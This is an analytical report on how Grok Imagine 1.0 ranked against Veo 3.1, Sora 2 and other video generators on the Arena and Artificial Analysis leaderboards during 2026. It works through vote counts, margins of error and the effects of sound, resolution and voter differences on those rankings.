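Eseandre Mordi of the news site Aigazine reported that Grok Imagine 1.0 scored 1397 points, two more than the standard Veo 3.1. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists 1400 for Grok and 1395 for Veo. Neither account mentions a 1080p version of Veo, so both probably describe the first days after 4 February.

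On 10 February, Arena added two 1080p versions of Veo 3.1, which already had about 9,000 votes each. Arena ranked the leading models that day as follows. The model names come from OpenEnvision Lab's copy of the list.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok Imagine 720p | 1402±9 | 13,668 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | Veo 3.1 Audio 1080p | 1401±12 | 8,979 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | Veo 3.1 Audio | 1395±11 | 23,412 | 1 to 6 |
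| 4 | Veo 3.1 Fast Audio | 1382±10 | 33,565 | 2 to 6 |
| 5 | Veo 3.1 Fast Audio 1080p | 1381±13 | 9,408 | 1 to 6 |
| 6 | Grok Imagine 480p | 1380±9 | 19,547 | 3 to 6 |
| 7 | Vidu Q3 Pro | 1351±8 | 18,306 | 7 to 8 |

Without the new 1080p entry, Grok Imagine would have led by seven points. The standard Veo 3.1 had already reached a similar score, leading LMArena's list with 1402±13 on 21 January, a week before Grok Imagine appeared. By 10 February it had fallen to 1395, a change well within its margin of error. The scale had not shifted between those dates, since Runway Gen4 Turbo, which received no votes in between, scored 1047 on both.

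Both Grok Imagine entries carried a "preliminary" tag. Arena keeps this tag on a model it tested anonymously before release until enough people have voted on it after release.

### What a one-point lead means

A one-point lead means that viewers would choose Grok Imagine's clip over Veo's 50.1% of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split would take about 464,000 direct comparisons. On 10 February, Arena had only 396,333 votes for the whole ranking, spread over 33 models. Veo 3.1 Audio 1080p had 8,979 votes against all its opponents, which would be 2% of the number needed even if every vote had been a comparison with Grok Imagine.

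Indirect comparisons through other models help to rank the two, but not nearly precisely enough. If the errors are independent, margins of 9 and 12 points on the two scores give a margin of about 15 points on the gap between them. Margins shrink at best with the square root of the number of votes, so reducing 15 points to 1 would take at least 225 times as many votes, or about 3 million for Grok Imagine and 2 million for Veo.

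If the errors follow a normal distribution and there was no reason beforehand to favor either model, the votes of 10 February imply a chance of about 55% that Grok Imagine was really the stronger of the two.

Arena's rank spread leads to the same conclusion. Grok Imagine's interval ran from 1393 to 1411. Three rivals' intervals overlapped it and none lay entirely above it, so Grok Imagine could have ranked anywhere from first to fourth. One of the three belonged to the fifth-placed Veo 3.1 Fast Audio 1080p, whose wide margin reached 1394, while the fourth-placed model's interval ended at 1392.

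Grok Imagine had a clearer lead over the Fast versions of Veo 3.1, at 20 and 21 points, with margins of error of about 13 and 16 points. Viewers would prefer its clips about 53% of the time, a small difference but probably a real one. Under Arena's more cautious rule for ties, however, the 720p entry tied with the next five entries, including its own 480p version.

### More votes, but still a tie in March

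By 6 March Grok Imagine had 66,616 votes and an Arena score of 1404±6. Veo 3.1 Audio 1080p was second at 1402±12. The following table shows how the lead changed over about a month. The fourth row comes from another Aigazine article, by Usman Salis, which appeared around the start of March.

| Date in 2026 | Grok Imagine 720p | Best Veo 3.1 entry | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February, first report | 1397 | 1395 | 2 |
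| Early February, second report | 1400 | 1395 | 5 |
| 10 February | 1402±9 | 1401±12 | 1 |
| Around 1 March | 1406±7 | 1402 | 4 |
| 6 March | 1404±6 | 1402±12 | 2 |

Grok Imagine led all five times, but these are not independent tests, because each later score includes most of the votes behind the earlier ones. On 6 March the intervals still overlapped, with Grok Imagine's (1398 to 1410) entirely inside Veo's (1390 to 1414). Grok Imagine's rank spread had narrowed slightly, to between first and third. The same calculation as before gives about a 61% chance that it was really ahead of Veo.

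The new votes made little difference because almost none of them were for Veo 3.1 Audio 1080p. It gained only 807 votes between 10 February and 6 March, while Grok Imagine gained almost 53,000. AITNT News (2026) copied a list of Google's entries from 24 February, in which the Veo entry already had about 9,800 votes, so it gained almost none in the next ten days. The standard Veo 3.1 gained none all month. Of Google's four Veo 3.1 entries, only Veo 3.1 Fast Audio still appeared regularly.

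Grok Imagine's extra votes therefore made its comparisons with other models, such as Kling 2.6 Pro and Hailuo 2.3, more precise. Veo's score remained as uncertain as before, so the margin of error on the gap between Grok Imagine and Veo fell only from 15 points to 13. Even unlimited votes for Grok Imagine alone would have reduced it only to 12, which was Veo's own margin.

Grok Imagine's margin of error also fell less than its vote count suggests. Five times as many votes should have cut it from 9 points to about 4, but it only fell to 6. This is probably because Arena gives less weight to very common pairings, so that a model's score does not depend too heavily on a few frequent opponents. The 720p entry took part in about 43% of all the votes added between the two dates, so many of its pairings must have been very common.

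A clear gap opened later. In a copy of Arena's ranking from about September, judging by the models listed, Grok Imagine had 1415±4 points from 554,050 votes and the best of the four Veo 3.1 entries had 1398±10, so the intervals no longer overlapped. A 17-point lead means that viewers would choose Grok Imagine's clip over Veo 3.1's about 52.4% of the time.

This makes it somewhat more likely that Grok Imagine was already the better model in February, but doesn't prove it. By the later ranking, Arena had several more months of votes from prompt authors only, and those votes may have involved different kinds of pictures. Grok Imagine still led Veo, but had fallen to twelfth place.

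### The effect of resolution and sound

The gap between Grok Imagine's 720p and 480p entries was much larger than its lead over Google. On 10 February the 720p entry, which ranked first, was 22 points ahead of the 480p entry. That gap corresponds to the 720p entry winning about 53% of votes between the two, and is too large to put down to chance. The 480p entry ranked below all four versions of Veo 3.1.

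Veo gained much less from moving from the standard setting to 1080p. The 1080p entry scored 6 points higher than the standard one for the full model and 1 point lower for Veo 3.1 Fast, both well within the margins of error. Grok Imagine's 720p limit therefore did not obviously hurt its ranking here, possibly because many people watch the clips in a small window.

Sound probably mattered more. Arena lists the older Veo 3 both with and without sound, and in February the version with sound scored 1331, while the silent one scored 1254. For Veo 3 Fast, the scores were 1322 and 1256. With gaps of this size, viewers would choose the version with sound about 60% of the time. Arena warns users that not all models produce audio, so a clip with sound sometimes competes against a silent one. Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 both generate sound, which would have helped them against silent models but gives neither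 an automatic advantage over the other.

Sound may also help explain why Grok Imagine's lead over Veo 3.1 was so much smaller at Arena than at Artificial Analysis. In Artificial Analysis's silent image-to-video ranking in April, Grok Imagine was 86 points ahead of the full Veo 3.1 and 42 ahead of Veo 3.1 Fast. At Arena in March, it led the best full version by 2 points and the best Fast version by 21. If viewers preferred Veo's soundtracks, hearing them would have narrowed the gap. But the two sites also differ in their voters, prompts and clip settings, any of which could have had the same effect.

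### No OpenAI model in the ranking

Arena's image-to-video ranking included no OpenAI models on 10 February, when it listed 33 models, or on 6 March, when it listed 37. Arena had added Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro to its text-to-video ranking on 14 October 2025, but its changelog doesn't record adding them to image-to-video. Sora 2 was available on Arena's website when video voting opened there, and Arena gives no reason for leaving it out of the image-to-video ranking.

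Grok Imagine's first place in image-to-video is therefore no evidence that it was better than Sora 2 at animating pictures. Arena did compare the two companies' models on text-to-video, where Sora 2 Pro ranked higher than Grok Imagine.

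## Arena's text-to-video ranking, where Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro stayed ahead

Grok Imagine 1.0 did less well in Arena's text-to-video ranking than it had in image-to-video. It entered in fourth place in late January 2026, behind Sora 2 Pro and two versions of Veo 3.1. By 12 May it had fallen to eighth, though its score had barely changed. Artificial Analysis had ranked it first at the same task.

### Four places lost to new entries

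Arena's saved rankings from January, March and May list each model's company, score and number of votes, but not its name. OpenEnvision Lab's February copy and CodeSOTA's *AI Video Generation Arena* (2026), a copy from March, include the names, which can be matched to the unnamed entries by vote count. For example, the Google entry with 12,508 votes in January must be Veo 3.1 Audio, which had 12,605 in February.

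| Entry | 27 January | February | 6 March | 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | not listed | not listed | not listed | 1457±9 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | not listed | not listed | not listed | 1435±9 |
| Veo 3.1 Audio 1080p | not listed | 1392±15 | 1381±16 | probably 1372±11 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast Audio 1080p | not listed | 1372±15 | 1378±14 | probably 1364±11 |
| Veo 3.1 Audio | 1370±14 | 1370±14 | 1371±14 | 1366±14 |
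| Sora 2 Pro | 1370±11 | 1368±10 | 1367±9 | 1368±8 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast Audio | 1366±13 | 1367±12 | 1366±11 | 1364±11 |
| **Grok Imagine 1.0** | **1357±12** | **1357±10** | **1358±9** | **1357±7** |
| Veo 3 Fast Audio | 1350±11 | 1350±11 | 1351±11 | 1349±11 |
| Sora 2 | 1339±10 | 1340±9 | 1342±8 | 1339±7 |
| Grok Imagine's place | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The two 1080p versions of Veo 3.1 had almost the same number of votes in May, so their scores for that month could be the other way round.

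Grok Imagine's clips already had 7,147 votes in the ranking that Arena (2026) dated 27 January, the day before xAI opened its API.

Arena added the 1080p versions of Veo 3.1 on 10 February, and both ranked above Grok Imagine, pushing it from fourth to sixth. The next two models added pushed it to eighth. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0. The three models ahead of Grok Imagine in January were still ahead in May, and no model below it had overtaken it.

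In September, Arena ranked Grok Imagine 17th with a score of 1343±7, 14 points lower than in May. Eight of the nine places it lost over the summer went to newer models, and the ninth went to Google's older Veo 3 Fast Audio, whose score had hardly changed. Sora 2 Pro was still at 1367, so the scale as a whole had not shifted. Arena gives no reason for Grok Imagine's lower score. The model probably did not get worse overall, because its image-to-video score was higher in September than in March.

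### Which gaps were large enough to count

In January, the order of the top four models could have been due to chance. Grok Imagine's score interval of 1345 to 1369 overlapped those of its six closest rivals, which gave it a rank spread of first to seventh. It was 13 points behind both Veo 3.1 Audio and Sora 2 Pro, so viewers would choose its clip over either of theirs about 48% of the time.

By 6 March Grok Imagine had 33,739 votes and a smaller margin of error, yet Arena (2026) gave it a wider rank spread, from first to tenth. The two 1080p versions of Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6 had joined the same narrow band of scores.

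One rival, Veo 3.1 Audio 1080p, had a clear lead over Grok Imagine that winter. In February it was 35 points ahead, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. In March it was 23 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 18, so the lead was still statistically significant. The exact size of the lead is doubtful, however, because Veo's score dropped 11 points between the two dates with only 342 new votes, too few to explain such a change. Arena may have changed how it filtered or weighted the votes.

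The gap to Sora 2 Pro became clearer as both models collected votes. By 12 May, Arena (2026) had 108,058 votes on Grok Imagine, more than on any other model in the ranking, and 33,475 on Sora 2 Pro. Sora 2 Pro led by 11 points, which was about as large as the margin of error on the gap. Under the assumptions used earlier for the image-to-video lead, this implies about a 98% chance that Sora 2 Pro was the stronger model.

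The evidence that the standard Veo 3.1 Audio stayed ahead is weaker, because Arena collected few new votes on it after January. In May it led by 9 points with a margin of error of about 16, which implies roughly an 87% chance that it was actually ahead.

Grok Imagine beat the standard version of Sora 2 on Arena. It led by 18 points in May, which corresponds to 52.6% of votes, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. It ranked above Sora 2 in text-to-video on both Arena and Artificial Analysis, but above Sora 2 Pro only on Artificial Analysis.

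### Opposite results a day apart

Arena's ranking from 27 January had Sora 2 Pro second and Grok Imagine fourth. The rankings that xAI copied from Artificial Analysis at the start of 28 January had Sora 2 Pro ninth and Grok Imagine first.

Artificial Analysis' January scores are not available, so the next table uses its earliest set that includes Grok Imagine, from 6 April. Arena's scores are from 6 March, the closest available date. A minus sign means Grok Imagine was behind.

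| Rival | Grok Imagine's lead at Artificial Analysis | Grok Imagine's lead at Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 14 | −13 | −27 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 15 | −8 | −23 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 33 | −9 | −42 |
| Sora 2 | 53 | 16 | −37 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 16 | 137 | +121 |

The Veo rows use Arena's standard entries, because the 1080p ones did not exist there in January.

Chance could explain some of the difference between the two tests on Veo 3.1, but hardly all of it. If Artificial Analysis' margins of error in April were about 9 points, as they were for similar models in June, the margin is about 21 points on the 27-point change for Veo 3.1 and about 18 points on the 42-point change for Sora 2 Pro. The tests must have differed in some way that mattered to viewers.

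### Sound

Artificial Analysis' voters judged silent clips, while Arena's could hear any sound a model produced. If this difference explains why the rankings disagree, models without sound should do much worse at Arena. Kling 2.5 Turbo, which has no sound, was 16 points behind Grok Imagine at Artificial Analysis and 137 behind at Arena. Google's Veo 3 is a cleaner comparison because Arena lists it both with and without sound. In March it had 1341 points with sound and 1257 without.

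That explains why Grok Imagine was so far ahead of Kling at Arena, but not why it was behind Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, which also generate sound. (CodeSOTA wrongly describes Sora 2 Pro as a model without audio.) For sound to reverse their order, viewers would also have to prefer Google's and OpenAI's soundtracks to xAI's. We can't tell from Arena's scores whether they did, but Artificial Analysis' later ranking with sound allows a more direct test.

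### Resolution

Grok Imagine could produce at most 720p. If that limit explained why it trailed Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro at Arena, it should have lost there mainly to sharper clips, and Artificial Analysis should have shown the models at more equal resolutions.

Higher resolution probably doesn't explain Veo 3.1's lead, because Grok Imagine was already behind the standard versions two weeks before Arena added the 1080p ones. The extra resolution also added little to Veo's score in the long run. By May, the better of the two 1080p entries was at most 8 points ahead of either standard entry.

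Sora 2 Pro is harder to judge because it can produce 1792×1024 video and Arena does not give the resolution it used. But Sora 2 is limited to 720p, and it also did much better against Grok Imagine at Arena than at Artificial Analysis. Sora 2 Pro's lead over Sora 2 was similar at the two sites, 25 points at one and 20 at the other, so higher resolution can explain only a small part of the disagreement between them.

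There is also some doubt about Grok Imagine's resolution. According to its log, Arena added a 480p version to the text-to-video ranking on 28 January, but the only Grok entry in the February and March copies is labelled 720p. The log has no record of a switch. In the image-to-video ranking, the 720p version was 22 points ahead of the 480p one, so the lower resolution could have kept Grok Imagine out of first place in January.

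The later scores suggest that Arena did not switch from 480p to 720p clips in late January. If it had, about 93% of the votes by May would have been on the 720p version, and a 22-point benefit should have raised the score by about 20 points, but it was 1357 on both dates. The 480p label was probably a mistake, or else resolution mattered much less for text-to-video.

### Users' own prompts

Arena's users wrote their own prompts, while Artificial Analysis used a prepared set. If this difference explains Grok Imagine's lower ranking on Arena, the model should do better on the kinds of scene Artificial Analysis chose than on those Arena's users typically requested.

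Nobody outside the companies can check this for the January result, because Artificial Analysis doesn't publish its prompts and Arena combines all its text-to-video votes into one overall ranking. For still images, Arena used to have separate categories for user-written prompts and prompts prepared in advance, which allowed the right kind of comparison, but it dropped them on 9 February.

Prepared prompts also make a ranking depend on fewer clips. If Artificial Analysis makes one clip per model for each of the 500 prompts in its current silent test, a model with 6,000 votes averages about 12 votes per clip. A few unusually good or bad clips could then shift its score, and more votes on the same clips would not correct this. Arena's users keep requesting new clips, so such luck averages out as votes accumulate. At Artificial Analysis, it could have raised or lowered Grok Imagine's score by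 as much as its two-point lead over Runway Gen-4.5 in April.

### Different voters

If voters' tastes were the cause, a change of voters within one site should move the scores by a similar amount. Arena's voters changed just before Grok Imagine arrived, when it began counting website votes alongside those from Discord on 21 January. Arena predicted then that scores would move as a wider audience brought more styles of prompt and more languages.

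LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) gives the December scores. LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2026) gives the scores from 12 January, when all the votes still came from Discord, and a later copy of the same page (2026) gives the scores for 21 January.

| Entry | 12 December | 12 January | 21 January | 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Veo 3.1 entry | 1383±14 | 1370±17 | 1379±17 | 1370±14 |
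| Sora 2 Pro | 1356±17 | 1341±13 | 1356±14 | 1370±11 |
| Sora 2 | 1325±16 | 1321±11 | 1327±12 | 1339±10 |
| Veo 3 Fast Audio | 1361±12 | 1360±10 | 1351±11 | 1350±11 |

In the 15 days after 12 January, Sora 2 Pro went from 29 points behind the leading version of Veo 3.1 to level with it. Sora 2 gained 18 points, while Veo 3 Fast Audio lost 10. Sora 2 Pro had dropped 15 points between December and 12 January without the new audience, so part of its recovery may be chance. But OpenAI's two models rose together, which makes it more likely that the two groups of voters really did differ.

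Without this shift, Sora 2 Pro might well have been below Grok Imagine when xAI's model entered the ranking. Sora 2 Pro's score from Discord voters was 1341, 16 points below Grok Imagine's first score. The comparison is rough because website users probably cast many of the votes on Grok Imagine, which has no separate Discord score.

The audience is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the disagreement over Sora 2 Pro. It is a less convincing one for Veo 3.1, which was already at the top when only Discord users were voting. The January change brought in both new voters and new prompts, so their effects can't be separated. Arena had also begun removing duplicate votes from its video rankings on 13 January, which may have changed the scores.

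### Different lists of competitors

The more strong models a leaderboard lists, the lower each one ranks on average. On 27 January, Google had four of Arena's top seven entries and OpenAI had two. Grok Imagine ranked fourth then and eighth in May, but it would have ranked third and fifth if only each company's best model were counted.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a third competitor should not change the gap between two others, so a different list of competitors should not by itself make Sora 2 Pro beat Grok Imagine at one site and lose to it at the other. In practice the fit is imperfect, and a video model that does unusually badly against a particular newcomer could lose points relative to all the others.

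Grok Imagine's and Sora 2 Pro's scores barely changed between March and May, even though two far stronger models, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0, joined the ranking. Grok Imagine went from 1358 to 1357 and Sora 2 Pro from 1367 to 1368. Seedance led Grok Imagine by 100 points, which means it would win 64% of votes between the two.

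## Artificial Analysis's ranking with sound

Artificial Analysis has a second text-to-video ranking, in which voters watch clips with sound. In June 2026, Grok Imagine 1.0 was eleventh in this ranking, behind Veo 3.1 and about level with both Sora 2 models. On the same day, it was fourth in the silent ranking, ahead of all of them. Sound is therefore the most likely reason Grok Imagine beat Veo 3.1 in Artificial Analysis's silent ranking but not at Arena. It explains the results for the Sora 2 models less well.

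### The June scores

In the silent ranking that Artificial Analysis published in June, only three models were ahead of Grok Imagine, all of them newer. In the ranking with sound, seven more had passed it, including Veo 3.1, Veo 3.1 Fast and Sora 2.

| Model | Place with sound | Score | Votes | Grok Imagine's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 4 | 1094±9 | 6,134 | 47.7% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 6 | 1089±9 | 5,080 | 48.4% |
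| Sora 2 | 9 | 1080±9 | 4,661 | 49.7% |
| **Grok Imagine 1.0** | **11** | **1078±9** | **6,600** | |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13 | 1072±9 | 4,322 | 50.9% |

Veo 3.1's 16-point lead means viewers would choose its clip over Grok Imagine's about 52% of the time. The margin of error on that gap is about 13 points, so the lead is small but probably real. Artificial Analysis put Veo 3.1 between third and seventh place and Grok Imagine between eighth and thirteenth. The gaps to the other three models in the table are too small to rule out a tie.

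Grok Imagine scored 155 points lower with sound than without, mostly because the two rankings use different scales. ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro, fixed at 1000 points in the June ranking with sound, had 1175 in the silent ranking in April. A model's drop is therefore meaningful only relative to other models' drops. The median drop was about 142 points among the sixteen models that appear in both Magic Hour's April copy of the silent scores and the June ranking with sound.

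| Model | Silent, April | With sound, June | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 1176 | 1080 | 96 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1215 | 1094 | 121 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1196 | 1072 | 124 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1214 | 1089 | 125 |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1241 | 1093 | 148 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1229 | 1078 | 151 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 1203 | 982 | 221 |
| PixVerse V5.6 | 1228 | 947 | 281 |

Grok Imagine dropped about 10 points more than the median model, a difference within the margin of error. Its sound was roughly average for this group. It lost its lead because Google's and OpenAI's models did better than average when sound was included.

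Some models did far worse with sound. PixVerse V5.6, from the Chinese company PixVerse, was one point behind Grok Imagine in the silent ranking and 131 points behind with sound. Viewers would choose about equally between the two models' silent clips, but would choose Grok Imagine's about 68% of the time with sound.

### Whether sound brings the two sites together

If sound explains the disagreement between Artificial Analysis and Arena, Artificial Analysis's scores with sound should be closer to Arena's than its silent scores are. The table gives Grok Imagine's lead over each rival in text-to-video, with a minus sign where it was behind. The Arena scores are from its 12 May ranking, the closest available date to June.

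| Rival | Artificial Analysis, silent | Artificial Analysis, with sound | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 14 | −16 | −9 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 15 | −11 | −7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 33 | 6 | −11 |
| Sora 2 | 53 | −2 | 18 |

The leads in Artificial Analysis's silent ranking differ from Arena's by 31 points on average, while those in its ranking with sound differ by only 12. With sound, the differences for the two Google models are 7 and 4 points, well within the margins of error, so the two sites' results for Veo 3.1 no longer conflict when both sets of voters can hear the clips.

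Sora 2 Pro still does 17 points better at Arena than in the ranking with sound, a gap about as large as chance could produce. Arena's audience changed in January, when Sora 2 Pro's score rose, and that change could account for the rest.

Sora 2, by contrast, did about 20 points better against Grok Imagine with sound at Artificial Analysis than at Arena, slightly more than chance would normally produce. Artificial Analysis tested the December 2025 version of Sora 2, whereas Arena had added the model in October and doesn't give a version. If OpenAI improved the model's sound in between, that could explain the difference, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

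### The same test for image-to-video

Grok Imagine's large lead over Veo 3.1 in silent image-to-video also disappeared in the ranking with sound. In August, Artificial Analysis gave 1084±7 points to Veo 3.1, 1076±6 to Grok Imagine and 1073±6 to Veo 3.1 Fast in that ranking. In the silent ranking in April, Grok Imagine had led Veo 3.1 by 86 points and Veo 3.1 Fast by 42.

With sound, Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 were close to equal on both sites. On Artificial Analysis, Grok Imagine was 8 points behind the full version of Veo 3.1, which gives it an expected 49% of votes between the two, and 3 points ahead of Veo 3.1 Fast. On Arena, where voters could also hear the clips, it had led the best full version by 2 points in March.

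The change of 94 points against the full Veo 3.1 is suspiciously large, though. In the silent ranking, the full model was 44 points below Veo 3.1 Fast, which is odd because it costs more than twice as much. Artificial Analysis dates both Veo entries in the ranking with sound to January 2026, when Google updated the model. The silent score may belong partly or wholly to the October version. The change of 39 points against Veo 3.1 Fast is probably a better guide to the effect of sound.

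### Other differences between the silent ranking and the ranking with sound

A clean test of sound's effect would play the same clips to the same people, with the sound on for some and off for others. Artificial Analysis's two rankings may differ in several ways besides sound, and each difference could have affected the scores.

Resolution can't explain why Sora 2 gained 55 points on Grok Imagine, more than Veo 3.1 or Sora 2 Pro did, because neither Sora 2 nor Grok Imagine can exceed 720p. Veo 3.1 could have gained on Grok Imagine simply by looking sharper if the text-to-video ranking with sound already used 1080p video in June. In October, Artificial Analysis promised 1080p only for its silent image-to-video ranking, which suggests that the image-to-video ranking with sound already had it.

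If old public votes counted only in the silent text-to-video ranking, as they did for image-to-video, Google's and OpenAI's models may have gained ground in the ranking with sound because the private evaluators liked them better than the public had. The evaluators are unlikely to have preferred 2025 models in general, because Seedance 1.5 pro and Alibaba's Wan 2.6, both from December 2025, lost ground to Grok Imagine there. They could still have preferred Google's and OpenAI's models in particular.

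By December, the two text-to-video rankings used prompt sets of different sizes. Artificial Analysis wrote the prompts for clips with sound to include dialogue, sound effects and music where a scene called for them. More scenes of people talking would be a harder test of how well models generate faces and lip movements, and could change the models' order even for viewers with the sound off. It is unknown whether the prompts already differed in June.

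Models that can't generate sound, such as Runway Gen-4.5, appear only in the silent ranking, but their absence here should have little effect on the gaps between the other models.

Arena's results make sound a stronger explanation than these alternatives. Arena's users wrote their own prompts and were separate from Artificial Analysis's evaluators, yet Grok Imagine trailed the two Veo models by almost as much in Arena's scores as in the ranking with sound. If different prompts or evaluators had caused the gap at Artificial Analysis, its similarity to Arena's would be a coincidence.

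### Other evidence about the soundtracks

Two other tests compared the sound of Google's and OpenAI's models but did not include xAI's. *VABench* (2026), an academic benchmark for models that generate sound and video together, scored Veo 3's speech clarity in text-to-video at 2.554, the highest of the nine systems it lists, and Sora 2's at 2.367. It did not test Veo 3.1.

Tom's Guide's *Sora 2 vs Veo 3.1* tried seven prompts written to test sound. In one, a person walks from an alley through a heavy metal door. Veo 3.1 won clearly because it muffled the outside noise as the person crossed the threshold and gave the footsteps an echo. In another, set in a basketball arena, the reviewer thought Veo's picture was poor but its sound was excellent. These are the opinions of one journalist, who knew which model had made each clip.

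Both tests suggest that Google's sound was better than OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis's scores suggest the opposite, since Sora 2 was 39 points behind Veo 3.1 without sound and only 14 behind with it. The newer version of Sora 2 may be part of the reason. Voters may also care more about whether the sound suits the scene than about clear speech and convincing echoes.

### When the ranking with sound began

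The ranking with sound existed by June 2026, but whether it existed on 28 January, when xAI announced its first place, is uncertain. Several clues suggest that it started in 2026:

- The image-to-video scores with sound contain no public votes from 2025, although Artificial Analysis kept such votes in the silent scores. The simplest explanation is that the ranking with sound did not exist while public votes still counted.
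- Veo 3 could generate sound from its release in 2025 and was in the silent ranking, but it is missing from the June list with sound. The Veo 3.1 entries in that list date from January 2026.
- Older models had no more votes than newer ones. Sora 2 Pro, available since September 2025, had 4,322 votes in June, while Veo 3.1 Lite, released in March 2026, had 4,764. A ranking that had been running since the winter would normally have more votes on its older models, unless the site deliberately showed the new ones more often.

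The vote counts are most consistent with voting that began in the spring, after xAI's announcement. If so, xAI had no Artificial Analysis ranking with sound to quote in January.

If Artificial Analysis had had a ranking with sound in January, Grok Imagine would probably not have led it. Six of the ten models above it in June came out after January. Without those six, and with the other June scores unchanged, it would have been fifth, behind Veo 3.1, Veo 3.1 Fast, Sora 2 and Vidu Q3 Pro. Sora 2 and Vidu Q3 Pro were only one or two points ahead of it. Arena, whose voters could hear the clips, ranked it fourth on 27 January.

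### How evaluators judge sound under the December 2026 rules

Artificial Analysis now scores clips with sound separately from silent clips and never pairs one with the other. A model therefore can't gain points in the ranking with sound just by beating models that don't produce sound.

Artificial Analysis asks evaluators to wear headphones and judge the sound as well as the picture, but they cast a single vote for the whole clip. A model with excellent sound and a weak picture can therefore get the same overall score as one with the opposite strengths. Artificial Analysis also ranks models by category, and two of its ten categories of ability directly concern sound. One covers effects, music and their timing, and the other covers dialogue and lip movements. About a fifth of comparisons come from these two because the system samples the categories evenly.

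Artificial Analysis adjusts each clip towards a loudness of −18 LUFS before the evaluators hear it, to stop a model from winning votes merely by being louder. LUFS is a scale for how loud a recording seems to a listener, measured downwards from the maximum level of a digital recording. The system would turn a clip at −24 LUFS up by 6 decibels and a clip at −12 LUFS down by 6.

The adjustment changes the volume of the whole clip by the same amount, so it doesn't alter the balance between sounds. If the music drowns out the speech, the evaluator still hears that fault.

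These rules are from the current version of the test. If Artificial Analysis was not yet adjusting the volume in June, a louder soundtrack could have helped some of the models that finished above Grok Imagine.

### How Arena handles sound

Arena ranks silent clips and clips with sound together. It added Google's Veo 3.1 models to its ordinary video rankings in October 2025, and its changelog lists no separate ranking for sound. Its voting guide has no rules about headphones or volume, so a vote from someone watching on a muted phone presumably counts as much as one from someone listening closely.

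Many of its voters clearly do listen, as the gap between Veo 3 with and without sound showed. The gap was even wider for Veo 3 Fast in Arena's text-to-video ranking of 6 March. The version with sound led by 100 points, which means it would be expected to win 64% of votes against the version without.

CodeSOTA credits sound with 124 points, but it gets that figure by comparing Veo 3.1 with sound to the older Veo 3 without it. Veo 3.1 scores about 40 points higher than Veo 3 when both have sound, so about 40 of the 124 points reflect other improvements between the two models.

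## The models that led before and after Grok Imagine 1.0

Models seldom led these rankings for long. In Artificial Analysis' silent text-to-video ranking, at least five models held the lead between October 2025 and April 2026. The models that took the lead after Grok Imagine 1.0 also led by much more than it had. By December 2026, Grok Imagine 1.0 was fifteenth in Arena's image-to-video ranking and its successor was eleventh. OpenAI had given up video generation by then.

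### Five leaders at Artificial Analysis

According to Kling AI (2025), Kling 2.5 Turbo led both the text-to-video and image-to-video rankings on 2 October 2025, less than a week after the company released it. Runway Gen-4.5 had taken the lead in text-to-video by 30 November. ForkLog quotes Runway's post about it, which gives the same score that The Decoder reported. Grok Imagine ranked first when xAI opened its API in January.

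| Model | Earliest known date in first place | Lead over the next model | Expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 2 October 2025 | unknown | unknown |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 30 November 2025 | 21 points over Veo 3 | 53% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 28 January 2026 | unknown | unknown |
| Seedance 2.0 | 6 April 2026 | 29 points over SkyReels V4 | 54% |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | by 10 April 2026 | 84 points over Seedance 2.0, in June | 62% |

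Each model may have taken the lead somewhat before the date in the table, and the list may be incomplete. By 30 November, Kling 2.5 Turbo was one point behind Google's Veo 3, so Veo 3 may have led for a while before Runway's model arrived.

Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) is a more likely missing leader. Artificial Analysis dates it to February 2026, a month before Seedance 2.0. In Magic Hour's copy of the silent text-to-video ranking from 6 April, Kling has 1241 points, 12 more than Grok Imagine. If Kling scored about as well in its first weeks, it overtook Grok Imagine in February, and xAI's first place in text-to-video lasted about a month at most.

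Grok Imagine probably stayed ahead longer in silent image-to-video, because the two models above it on 6 April, Seedance 2.0 and PixVerse V6, came out only in March. Seedance led by 23 points, which means viewers would choose its clip over Grok Imagine's about 53% of the time.

### Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, makes Seedance 2.0. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* explains that Seedance 2.0 generates sound and picture jointly in a single system, while ByteDance's earlier model generated them in parallel. The article gives a price of 30 cents a second for 720p video with sound through Higgsfield.ai. That is $18 a minute, more than four times the price of Grok Imagine 1.0.

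HappyHorse-1.0 first appeared without its maker's name. Blockport's *Alibaba’s HappyHorse-1.0 Tops AI Video Rankings* reported that it joined Artificial Analysis' rankings around 7 April and quickly rose to the top of several. On 10 April its team opened an account on X and identified itself as part of Alibaba's ATH AI Innovation Unit, and Alibaba's main account confirmed this. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026) reported that the model was still in a closed test and that an API would follow.

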